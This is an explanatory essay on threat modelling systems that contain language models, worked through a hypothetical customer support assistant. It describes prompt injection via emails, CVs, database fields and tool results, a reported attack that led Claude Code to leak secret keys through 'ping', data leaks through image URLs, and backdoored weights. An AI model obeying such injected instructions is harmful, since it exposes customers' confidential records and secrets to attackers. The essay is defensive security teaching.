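# Modelling the security behaviour of AI components within larger systems

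## What a threat analysis needs to know about an AI component

A threat model is a structured account of what a system protects, from whom, how someone could attack it and what prevents the attack. Software engineers have written threat models since the 1990s, preferably during design, when the system is still easy to change. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* lists four questions: what the team is working on, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the result is good enough.

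More and more of these systems contain an AI component, meaning a trained model and the interface through which the rest of the system uses it. The model may be a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, or a large language model, which continues a text. The threat model has to describe how the component behaves, and the usual ways of describing software are poorly suited to this.

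### The parts of a threat model

The analysis starts from assets and adversaries. An asset is anything whose exposure, corruption or loss would hurt the owner or the users, such as customer records or a working service. An adversary is a person with a goal and some stated means of pursuing it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) separates adversaries by their means into users who can only type prompts, people who control a web page or email that the system will later read, and insiders with access to logs and settings. It also distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. A vulnerability is a weakness, a threat is a harmful event that the weakness makes possible, and risk combines the likelihood of that event with exposure and impact.

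Next the analyst draws the system, usually as a data flow diagram. It shows processes (running programs), data stores, external entities such as people and outside services, and the data flows between them. The analyst then adds trust boundaries, which are lines across which the level of trust or privilege changes. Every flow that crosses one needs authentication, authorisation and validation, according to Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling*.

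Mistakes in a system diagram lead to mistakes in the security analysis. In their 2006 article *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues work through a sales-reporting system whose first diagram has a database that nobody reads. The customer had never mentioned a reader, so the designer left out the reader and every threat that comes with reading the data. Their corrected diagram also shows the salespeople's computers simply as external entities, because an attacker doesn't have to use the company's software.

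The analyst then goes through the diagram element by element, looking for threats. The best-known checklist is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created in 1999, according to Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*. Its name comes from the initials of six categories of threat, each of which violates one security property.

| Threat | Property at stake | Example |
|---|---|---|
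| Spoofing | Authentication | An attacker forges a login token and passes as a real user |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters the amount in a payment request on its way to the server |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies placing an order and the logs cannot settle it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A service returns more fields than the caller needs |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests uses up the database connections |
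| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A badly configured role gives an ordinary user administrator rights |

Processes are open to all six STRIDE threats. Data flows and data stores face tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, while external entities face spoofing and repudiation. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet show that components which are individually safe from a threat stay safe when combined. Many threats appear only when an engineer joins the components, because doing so breaks an assumption that one of them relied on.

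An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts "open the safe" at the root and the ways of doing it below. Some nodes are alternatives, such as picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination. Others are steps that the attacker must all complete. To overhear the combination, for example, a thief must get the owner to say it aloud and must also listen in. If the analyst puts a cost on each leaf, a node whose children are alternatives takes the cost of the cheapest, and a node whose children are all required takes their sum. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Raising that person's pay until the bribe costs $80,000 makes a different attack the cheapest, at $60,000. The tree also records assumptions, since each branch the analyst marks "impossible"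 is a claim that somebody can check.

A threat analysis needs to look hardest at the system's trusted computing base. *Trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines this as all the protection mechanisms in hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. "Trusted" means relied upon, and security can fail if any of these parts fails, so designers try to keep the base small. The standard arrangement places a reference monitor between an untrusted program and everything worth protecting. The monitor is code that permits or refuses each request according to a written policy, and no request can bypass it.

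### What the analysis takes for granted

A threat analysis relies on assumptions about components that are so ordinary that analysts seldom write them down. One is that a component has a specification. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) illustrates this with a program that computes taxes. One module works out income, another works out deductions, and the last prints the return. For any input, each module's output is either right or wrong. An engineer who finds a bad return can therefore trace the fault to a module, and repairing that module should never make the whole program less correct. Kästner and colleagues concede that most real specifications are informal or unwritten, but the assumption only requires that somebody could supply one on demand.

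Analysts also assume that code and data are separate, or that an engineer can separate them. For example, processors have a "no-execute" bit that marks a region of memory as data, so that the processor does not run anything stored there. In a parameterised database query, the program sends the command and the user's value separately, so the database engine never treats the value as a command.

They also assume repeatable behaviour. If a filter rejects a malicious file today, it will reject the same file tomorrow, so a passed test is evidence of how it will behave later.

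Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are stop signs, so a classifier that recognises road signs has no precise specification. That is why developers use machine learning for the task in the first place. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) identifies this lack of a specification as a central obstacle to formal verification, which needs a precise mathematical statement of what the system should do. Developers instead have an accuracy figure averaged over sample inputs, which does not measure how the classifier performs on inputs chosen by an attacker. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe cases in which altered images made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs, sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes and led security systems to misidentify people wearing glasses.

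The other two assumptions hold up better. A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same image, though a tiny change to the image can change the answer. A picture of a sign also cannot make the classifier perform a different task. Apart from attacks that extract training data, the worst outcome is a wrong label from a known list, so an analyst can check what the rest of the system would do with each label. Combining such components can still produce unexpected results. Kästner and colleagues recount an experiment on an image-captioning system built from three models. When the researchers replaced the object detector's flawed output with perfect output, the caption for a picture of a teddy bear got worse and mentioned a person who was not there.

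All three assumptions fail for a language model. Its output can be any text rather than a label, and if other software turns that text into actions, the range of outputs becomes a range of actions. Its behaviour also varies, because most deployments pick each next word partly at random. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem by imagining memory protection built on a no-execute bit that works only with some probability. If a monitor refuses improper requests 99% of the time, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%. A real attacker would adapt between attempts and probably do better. Switching off the random choice makes runs more repeatable, but the analyst still does not know how the model will respond to an email that nobody has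 tried.

Scale makes this worse even without an attacker. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* points out that a behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global product.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The remaining assumption, that code and data are separate, fails in prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions in text that the developer meant it to treat only as data. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules, although one attack can do both. Security researchers call a prompt injection attack indirect when the instruction arrives inside a document, web page or email and the attacker never interacts with the system directly.

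*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns against comparing the two attacks and concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database language into a web form and a careless program pastes it into a query. Parameterised queries prevent this because a database engine handles commands and values differently. A language model has no such separation, since it only processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Developers can mark the untrusted passages,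 train the model to give priority to the operator's instructions or add a detector for suspicious text, but David C regards each of these as an attempt to impose a distinction that the technology does not contain.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers in systems security and machine learning, reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past both delimiters and detectors. It conjectures, but does not prove, that they always will. A threat analysis needs only the weaker claim that nobody can currently guarantee the separation, and the evidence for that is strong.

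Models would lose much of their usefulness if they were forbidden to act on anything they find in data, so a ban is not a solution either. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an assistant that is asked to summarise one item in a bug tracker, finds that the item depends on another, and summarises both. Here too, outside text has changed the task, but the change is welcome. They compare this with web pages that load scripts from elsewhere. Browsers can manage such scripts because they track where each one came from and can confine it, whereas a language model has no reliable way to track the source of text or confine its effects.

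David C prefers an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a privileged program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at a commercial timesharing company. Users there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing data.

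Every line of the compiler was correct, but Hardy traced the problem to its holding authority from two sources, the user and the company. It could not state which one it was using for a given write. Hardy proposed using capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it, so that the user's output could go only where the user was entitled to write.

Like the compiler, a language model with tools acts on text from strangers with its owner's authority. David C calls it "inherently confusable", because no such remedy is available inside the model. The remaining option is to limit the damage that confusion can cause. David C takes a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. The rule is sound, but it is hard to follow in a product designed to use private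 data in response to strangers' messages.

### The support assistant

One such product is a customer support assistant, a language model that reads customers' emails, looks up confidential customer records and sends replies. It is the example from here on, and it has seven parts.

| Part | What it does | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Receives emails | Anyone in the world |
| Customer database | Holds one confidential record per customer, including a registered email address | The company and its customers |
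| Prompt assembly | Ordinary code that joins the company's fixed instructions, the email and any lookup results into one text | Inbox, tool executor, company |
| Language model | Takes that text and returns new text, which may include requests to use a tool | Prompt assembly |
| Tool executor | Ordinary code that recognises those requests and carries them out with the company's credentials | Language model |
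| Send-email tool | Sends a given message to a given address | Tool executor |
| Human approver (optional) | An employee who releases or stops each outgoing email | Tool executor |

The assistant starts a fresh prompt for each incoming email and keeps no memory of earlier emails. The model can request a lookup of any customer's record. The executor returns the result to prompt assembly for another round, and this can repeat several times before the model requests to send an email. The assistant cannot change records. In the basic version, the executor checks only that a request is well formed, and there is no approver.

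The property to protect is that information from a customer's record may leave the company only in an email to that customer's registered address. This information includes paraphrases of the record and one-word answers to questions about it. Support staff, including the approver, may read records.

Suppose a stranger writes in about a late parcel and, in a paragraph disguised as a note from the company's engineers, asks for a named customer's record to be included in the reply. Prompt assembly puts this paragraph into the prompt. If the model follows the instruction, it requests the lookup, receives the record and requests an email to the stranger. The executor carries out both requests because both are well formed. The stranger now has the record, even though every part with a specification has met it. The same thing could happen without an attacker if two customers share a name and the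 model picks the wrong one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rightly treats the two cases alike and defines the objective as preventing the prohibited action whatever its cause.

An approver may catch the email, though a tired one may miss it, and approval protects only the routes it covers. The paper describes a real attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file led the assistant to read secret keys and pass them to `ping` as part of an address. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker.

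*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* excludes the language model from the trusted computing base, which includes the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor. Its security argument is meant to hold for any model, even one with a backdoor. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, includes the model's weights and standing instructions in the base because their compromise would undermine security, but also calls the model an untrusted code generator whose output needs checking. The disagreement is partly about definitions. A practical test for a particular design is to assume the model produces the worst possible output and check what would stop it. In the basic support assistant, nothing would, because the only safeguard is a sentence in the fixed instructions telling the model not to disclose other people's data. This makes the model the enforcement mechanism,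 and therefore part of the base, whatever the designers intended.

### The questions a component model must answer

An analyst who cannot specify an AI component can still describe it well enough to reason about the system around it. The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) recommends treating the model as one component among others and documenting its inputs, outputs and limitations, including uncertainties and bounds on values. For security purposes, this means answering four questions.

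A threat analysis has to list everything that can influence the component. For the support assistant, that means everything that prompt assembly puts into the prompt, including the email and any database field that a customer filled in. Microsoft calls prompt assembly a security boundary in its own right because trust assumptions accumulate there unnoticed, and AI-specific diagram methods show it in the diagram.

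A threat analysis needs to know what the component can output. The cautious assumption for a language model is that it can output any text, including any well-formed tool request. An analyst may assume a narrower range, but should give a reason for it.

A threat analysis needs to know what the component's outputs can cause. This depends on the executor's checks and credentials, which are outside the model. David C measures impact as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. For the basic support assistant, the worst case is that any record could be sent to any address.

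The analysis also needs to record how sure the analyst is of each answer. Suppose an executor refuses every recipient except the registered address of the customer whose record it has just fetched. Ordinary code enforces that limit, so it holds as long as the code is correct. A claim that the model usually ignores requests to use a different recipient only describes a frequency, and it holds, at best, for the attacks somebody has tried and the version of the model they tested.

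## Drawing the AI component into the system diagram

An analyst can learn most of what a threat analysis requires about an AI component by drawing the component in enough detail. The analyst lists every input and output, separates the model from the ordinary code around it, marks the trust boundaries, applies STRIDE to each element, and notes which code could stop an attack at each boundary crossing. Microsoft advises drawing the system as it runs rather than as the design documents describe it. For an AI component, that means reading the code that builds the prompt and finding out what enforces human approval.

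### Inputs and outputs

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) lists eight types of AI asset that an attacker might want to read or change: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, training settings, validation criteria and validation results. The analyst then breaks each type into components, because an attacker usually reaches only some of them.

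In the support assistant example, the company downloaded the model from an outside supplier and runs it on its own servers. If the supplier ran it instead, every prompt would leave the company, so each lookup would break the rule about where record data may go.

| Input | In the support assistant | Who can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company's fixed instructions | Staff who can edit them |
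| User text | The email | Anyone |
| Retrieved documents | None | |
| Tool results | Customer records | Staff, and customers who fill in their own details |
| Memory | None kept between emails | |
| Tool descriptions | Text telling the model which tools exist and how to request them | The tools' developers |
| Training and fine-tuning data | Whatever the supplier used | The supplier, its contractors, and authors of any web pages it collected |
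| Weights | The downloaded file | The supplier, and anyone who can replace the file |

| Output | In the support assistant | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The draft reply | The recipient |
| Tool calls | Requests to look up a record or send an email | The tool executor |
| Scores | None used | |
| Memory writes | None | |
| Logs and error messages | Copies of prompts and outputs | Staff who maintain the system |
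| Timing | The delay before a reply | The sender can measure it |

Somebody should check each "none", because an assistant recorded as having no memory may still have some. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* that when several users share a model server, stored intermediate results can carry one user's text into another's answer.

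Other inputs are easy to miss because people don't usually think of them as text for the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, give an example from OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer. Its code copied the name of the working folder into the system prompt. Folder names can contain line breaks and invisible characters, so a person who could name the folder could add instructions to the prompt.

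The last two rows of the input table cover events that happened before the company had the model. Batzolis and colleagues divide the life of a language model into 32 stages, separating activities that expose different material to different attackers. For example, people who write example answers can corrupt fine-tuning, while people who rank answers can corrupt the later training that teaches the model human preferences. A model can also behave well at full numerical precision but differently after compression, so the inventory should name the exact file in use. If the company later trains the model on logged emails, strangers can gradually influence the weights through the emails they send.

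The diagram is more useful if it records how much control an attacker has over each item. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues grade this control, from changing anything at will down to "contribute", which means adding material without being able to read the rest. A stranger who emails the support assistant has full control over the email but can only contribute to the prompt, and can influence the output through it. Prompt injection requires only the ability to contribute, so keeping the system prompt secret doesn't prevent it.

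### Splitting the component

The support assistant already separates prompt assembly, the language model and the tool executor, but the executor both recognises requests in the model's text and carries them out. The diagram should show these jobs as separate processes, an output parser and a tool executor, because they fail in different ways. A faulty parser might mistake a quoted example for a real request, or run part of the model's text as code. A faulty executor might carry out a correctly parsed request that it should have refused.

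Zhang and colleagues distinguish seven pieces of ordinary code in a local assistant, including the part that writes to memory and the part that checks permissions. They argue that the whole system can be unsafe even when each component is correct. For example, the parser may strip out the model's refusal, or the permission check may run after the action.

Their evidence comes from OpenClaw's published security advisories. They wrote search rules for two code scanners and tested them on 217 advisories that appeared after they had finalised the rules. With the new rules, one scanner flagged 66.8% of the advisories, up from 21.7%, and the other flagged 75.1%, up from 13.8%. The rules produce many false alarms on current code, and one project can't show how common such faults are elsewhere. Still, the advisories document many security faults in the code around a model, and general-purpose scanners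 missed most of them.

### Trust boundaries and STRIDE

The diagram needs more than a trust boundary around the company's systems, because text from a stranger keeps moving through those systems after it crosses that boundary. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that look for security holes, uses three more. A model boundary separates the trained model from the software built on top of it. A context boundary separates trusted instructions from text that arrives while the system is running, and an execution boundary separates generated text from real actions.

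Placing the context boundary takes some judgement. Dehghantanha treats web pages, uploads and emails as hostile, but not vetted collections with access control. The customer database fits neither category, because only the company can read it but customers write parts of it. It is safer to put the customer-written fields on the untrusted side of the boundary.

For each crossing, Zhang and colleagues ask what attacker-controlled data crosses, what privileged operation follows, and which component is between the two. The support assistant has seven crossings.

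| Flow | Boundary | What could cross, and what follows | Where a check could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender → inbox | Company, inward | Any text, from any claimed address | Mail server |
| Customer → customer database | Company, inward | Instructions typed into an address field, which later lookups return | Sign-up form |
| Supplier → model weights → language model | Company, inward, then model | A file with hidden behaviour, which then handles every email | Download procedure |
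| Inbox → prompt assembly | Context | A paragraph that the model takes for the company's instructions | Prompt assembly |
| Customer database → tool executor → prompt assembly | Context | A confidential record joins a stranger's text in one prompt | Tool executor, prompt assembly |
| Language model → output parser → tool executor | Execution | A well-formed request for any record or any address | Parser for form, executor for permission |
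| Tool executor → send-email tool → recipient | Company, outward | Record data, to any address | Tool executor, approver |

The remaining flows cross no boundary. Prompt assembly reads the fixed instructions and tool descriptions and passes the finished prompt to the model, the executor sends lookups to the database, and the processes write to a log. These flows still need review, because a lookup carries the company's credentials even when a stranger's email caused it.

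STRIDE then lists the threats for each element. The diagram has four external entities, five data stores and five processes. Two threats for each entity, three for each store and six for each process make 53, not counting the flows. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) also applies repudiation to data stores, which is sensible for a log used to settle disputes. The table shows which threat to look at first for each element.

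| Element | Kind | Threat to look at first |
|---|---|---|
| Email sender | External entity | Spoofing: a stranger writes from a customer's address |
| Recipient | External entity | Spoofing: an attacker's address passes for the customer's |
| Model supplier | External entity | Spoofing: someone publishes a model under the supplier's name |
| Approver (optional) | External entity | Repudiation: nobody can show who released an email |
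| Inbox | Data store | Denial of service: a flood of messages buries the real ones |
| Customer database | Data store | Tampering: a customer stores instructions in a field |
| Instructions and tool descriptions | Data store | Information disclosure: the model repeats them in a reply |
| Model weights | Data store | Tampering: someone replaces or alters the file |
| Log | Data store | Information disclosure: copies of records reach people who may not read them |
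| Prompt assembly | Process | Spoofing: an email passes for a note from the company |
| Language model | Process | Tampering: text in the prompt changes the task |
| Output parser | Process | Elevation of privilege: the parser runs model text as code |
| Tool executor | Process | Elevation of privilege: a stranger obtains lookups with the company's credentials |
| Send-email tool | Process | Information disclosure: a record goes to the wrong address |

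The language model faces the other five threats as well. An attacker might redirect prompts to a different model server (spoofing) or send one email that triggers endless lookups (denial of service). The model might put another customer's details in a reply (information disclosure). If the log doesn't link a sent email to the text that led to it, nobody can establish the cause (repudiation). A sender with no rights in the system can act through the model's requests (elevation of privilege).

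Analysts disagree about which threat category prompt injection belongs to. Nagaraja and colleagues count it as tampering, while *ASTRIDE* (2025) extends STRIDE with a new category for attacks specific to AI agents. The choice of category matters less than recording both where hostile text enters and where it takes effect. Zhang and colleagues split tampering in two because cleaning text before it enters the prompt does not stop a dangerous argument from reaching a tool.

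### What a single box hides

Many diagrams would show the support assistant as one process called "AI assistant", with emails going in, replies coming out and a line to the customer database. This drawing is accurate but incomplete, showing two boundary crossings where the detailed version shows seven.

Suppose an attacker opens an account and types an instruction into the address field, asking for another customer's record. The attacker then emails a harmless question about a parcel, and a filter on incoming email finds nothing wrong. The model looks up the attacker's record, the executor returns it to prompt assembly, and the instruction arrives in the second round as part of a tool result. If the model follows the instruction, the executor fetches the other customer's record and sends it out. The single-box diagram shows the database as a trusted internal store and omits the loop back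 to prompt assembly, so the analyst has no reason to think of this attack.

A single box labelled "the AI" also hides which component holds the authority. The model has no credentials and can only produce text, while the executor can read every record. An analyst who sees only that box will probably try to fix a leak by rewriting the model's instructions. If the diagram shows the executor separately, the analyst can ask why it doesn't restrict recipients.

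Some methods make the omission worse. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare study that builds attack trees, assumes that flows inside a trust boundary are secure because the parts trust each other. The study drew eight boundaries, so the assumption applied to fewer flows. If it were applied to a single box, everything between the email and the reply would be treated as secure.

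### Boundaries that end in physical action

Nagaraja and colleagues use the same kind of diagram for a ground robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. A nearby server builds the prompt, sends it to a language model hosted by an outside company, and turns the model's plan into commands for the robot. They draw one trust boundary around the server and another around the robot, and search for threats at six boundary crossings. The physical surroundings are an external entity with flows in both directions, because the robot senses and acts on them.

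They trace three attacks from the outside world to unsafe movement. In the first and simplest, a user types a malicious instruction. In the second, the attacker puts text in front of a camera. Software adds a description of the scene to the prompt, and the model may treat the text as an instruction. In the third, the model's host calls an outside service while preparing the plan, and that service returns hostile text. This exchange bypasses the robot's own server, so the server can't check it. Drawing the model as an external entity with its own connection to the outside service makes this gap visible.

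In all three attacks, no component between the user interface and the robot independently checks whether the plan is safe. The last crossing is a good place for a check because speeds and positions are numbers. Ordinary code can reject a command that exceeds a speed limit or enters a forbidden area, whatever led the model to propose it. Writing code that recognises a paraphrased customer record in an email would be much harder.

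Blocking is a less reliable remedy here, though. An email that the system holds back does no harm, but a robot that loses its connection may keep carrying out its last command unless it has a fail-safe. The analyst therefore has to ask what happens when a flow stops, as well as when an attacker alters it.

The study draws on published attacks against real robots, but the researchers didn't test this design. Their boundary around the server encloses the user interface, the prompt builder and the code that issues commands, so a malicious instruction crosses it once and then passes between trusted components. The researchers find this only by following the whole chain. A context boundary at the prompt builder would have shown the danger in the diagram.

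### Comparing the notations

The ordinary data flow diagram has no symbol for a training set or a prompt, and several methods add them. STRIDE-AI, which Mauri and Damiani introduced in 2021, has the analyst mark AI assets from data collection through to deployment, list how each could fail, and work out which security property the failure would violate. von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, object that the analyst has to do this matching by hand. (A newer framework, *STRIDE-AI* (2026), shares the name but is a different method, which has analysts tag "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the data flows.)

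von der Assen and colleagues built a tool, ThreatFinderAI, to automate the matching. It offers 72 diagram symbols for AI assets and looks each one up in published threat catalogues. They tested it on a healthcare platform for which four experts had identified 44 threats. The tool's catalogue held 96, including all of the experts' threats. Seven people with no security background then used it, and the experts judged that four of them, one a pharmacist, had found every relevant threat. Users still had to discard the irrelevant suggestions themselves. With so few participants, the result shows that a tool can remind people of known threats, but not that it finds what the experts had missed.

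A second trial shows how a catalogue lookup can mislead. A law firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters from customer data and case files from an outside service. The participants chose confidentiality of customer data as their goal and treated the case files as less critical because they belonged to somebody else. After filtering, the tool returned three threats, all about data leaks. It left out prompt injection, even though outside documents in a prompt are a standard route for it. The filter was based on each asset's value to the firm, but the case files mattered because they could affect the model's behaviour.

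MAESTRO sorts components into layers instead of adding symbols. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* describes seven: the model, data operations, agent frameworks, infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of people and services. In the support assistant, the customer database and the fixed instructions belong to data operations, while prompt assembly, the parser and the executor belong to the agent framework. The layers help modellers remember parts that a diagram of the main data flows leaves out, such as logging and credential storage. They help less with following an attack, because data doesn't move through the layers in order. The process compensates for this with separate steps for trust boundaries and for threats that cross layers, including the confused deputy.

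*RAD-AI* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) divides the diagram into deterministic and non-deterministic regions. Wherever a flow crosses between them, the designer notes the type of output, how accurate it should be, how often the model changes and what the system does when the model fails. This is good documentation, and it makes the designer decide on a fallback. But the line between the regions is not a trust boundary. The inbox is fully deterministic and full of hostile text, and a model with random choice switched off would give repeatable answers but could still obey an attacker. Larsen and Moghaddam designed the notation for classical machine learning and leave language models to future work, so a typical entry, such as a minimum precision for a classifier, has no obvious equivalent for a written reply.

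None of these notations lets the analyst see inside a model that somebody else trained. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues deal with this by writing down assumptions at the boundary where the model arrives. A backdoor, for example, is hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input switches on. The attacker has to contribute to the training data and get the trigger into an input. Anyone can email the support assistant, so the second condition already holds. The analyst then has to state whether an outsider could have contributed to the training data, and give a reason.

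Their acceptable reasons include records of where the model came from, the producer's reputation and the amount of outside research on the model. These reasons differ in strength. A good reputation is evidence of careful staff, but weak evidence that nobody planted text on a web page that the supplier collected. The approach still improves on an unlabelled box, because a reviewer can dispute a written assumption. The two worked examples illustrate the approach but do not test it.

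### Attack catalogues and an industrial comparison

An analyst can use catalogues of known attacks to label the places in a diagram where an attack could pass. MITRE ATLAS describes techniques against AI systems, arranged by attack stage from reconnaissance to final impact. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a shorter list of risks in products that use language models. Nagaraja and colleagues label threats at the robot's boundary crossings with entries from both, and from MITRE ATT&CK, which covers conventional attacks on computers and networks. They needed all three because each covers only part of the system. The entries' identifiers also let a reviewer look up what the analyst meant.

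A catalogue works less well as a starting point. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that an analyst who starts with ATLAS must fit every step of every attack to the product, and repeat the work whenever a new attack appears. They prefer to record once what an attacker could do to each asset, then compare new attacks with that record. An analyst can use both approaches, and for a small system like the support assistant, this adds little work.

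*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on a real product that resembles the support assistant. The product reads customers' emails and attachments and produces market reports. Its diagram has 27 data flows and 10 processes, 3 of which use language models. The researchers applied ThreatFinderAI and two methods without tools: AIaaS, which lists STRIDE threats for groups of AI assets, and ADMIn, which starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs. They then matched each method's threats to the OWASP list. The last column below shows where each risk would appear in the support assistant's diagram.

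| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found | Inbox or database → prompt assembly |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found | Send-email tool → recipient |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed | Supplier → model weights |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found | Supplier → model weights |
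| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed | Language model → output parser |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed | Tool executor |
| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed | Fixed instructions, through a reply |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | None: it searches no documents |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed | A wrong answer in a reply |
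| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found | Repeated lookups |

Of the nine categories that applied, AIaaS covered three and the other two methods covered four each. All three methods missed the same five, including improper output handling, where other software uses the model's output without checking it, and excessive agency, where the system can do more than its task requires. Both problems arise after the model has produced its output, in the parser and executor, which a diagram doesn't show if it draws the AI component as a single box. The methods did better with attacks on the model's data and inputs. Drawing the parser and executor separately would probably help, but the study didn't test that. Misinformation is harder to place in any diagram, because the harm depends on whether a person believes the reply.

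These results come from one system, and the researchers matched the threats to categories themselves. They left a category blank when the match was unclear, so another team might have counted a few more categories as found.

Seven of the product's developers also rated the methods, and ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, including the effort of regular use. The developers had read a report about the methods but had not applied any of them, so their ratings of effort are guesses. The report also included how well each method had covered the OWASP list, which may have influenced their other answers. Their comments on adoption are easier to trust. They asked for templates, a short training session and a connection to the system where they already track their work.

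## Choosing what to assume about the component's behaviour

The diagram shows where hostile text enters the component and where the component's output takes effect. The component's behaviour determines whether an attack can get from one to the other. The analyst therefore needs a behavioural model, an assumption about which outputs the component can produce for given inputs.

The most faithful behavioural model is a probability distribution. If x is everything in the prompt, the component returns each possible output y with some probability P(y | x). *ProbGuard* (2025) applies the same idea to a whole agent, which it models as moving randomly between states as it acts. Nobody can write down this distribution for a language model, because there are far too many prompts and every update changes the probabilities. Ruling out impossible outputs doesn't help much either, because a model that samples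 from its full list of next words gives every text a nonzero probability.

Analysts replace the distribution with something simpler. In this table, Out(x) is the set of outputs they treat as possible for the prompt x.

| No. | Assumption | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intended behaviour | Out(x) = I(x), the outputs the developer would accept for x |
| 2 | Any output | Out(x) = Y, every output the format allows |
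| 3 | Any output after untrusted input | Out(x) = Y if x contains untrusted text, and I(x) if it does not |
| 4 | Bounded output | Out(x) = S(x), a stated set, as long as a stated condition C holds |
| 5 | Measured rate | For x drawn from a defined set of tests, the output is harmful with probability p |

### What each assumption implies for the support assistant

If the model always does what its developer intended, the basic support assistant is secure. It looks up the right customer and writes only to that customer, so the executor needs no further checks. This assumption takes no effort to make, but an analyst who relies on it will miss both the stranger's injected instruction and the mix-up between two customers with the same name. It is still useful for checking that a design works when nobody attacks it. Villa and Kohno (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations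 of Cryptography to AI*, call this property completeness and define it separately from robustness against an adversary. A design needs both, because an executor that refused every request would be robust but useless.

Under the any-output assumption, the analyst ignores the model's training and instructions and plans for every output the format allows. Engineers who verify software call this "havoc". In *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a standard format for verification tasks, a havoc statement gives a variable an arbitrary value, and the proof has to hold for every possible value. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) represent a language model in Dafny, a programming language with a proof checker, as a procedure with no body that may return any action of the declared type. They then prove that the code around the model lets out only permitted actions, whatever the model returns. *Language-Based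 Agent Control* (2026) also treats the model as an arbitrary function, and *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves its safety rules for every sequence of actions by a hostile model, provided that no action can bypass the monitor.

Applying the assumption to the support assistant exposes a flaw in an executor that sends email only to the registered address of the customer whose record it fetched last. An attacker who is also a customer could get the model to look up the victim's record, then the attacker's own, and then email both to the attacker, and the executor would allow every step. A stricter executor would enforce a one-customer rule. After the first lookup for an incoming email, it would refuse to look up anyone else or to send email to any address except that customer's registered one.

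Even then, the model could leak the record through an image in the email. The recipient's mail program fetches the image from a web address, and the model could write the record into that address. Simon Willison describes a leak of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026). The executor should therefore also remove images and web addresses from replies. The analyst can then conclude that no injected instruction will send a customer's record to somebody else, as long as the code is correct and data can leave the system only by email.

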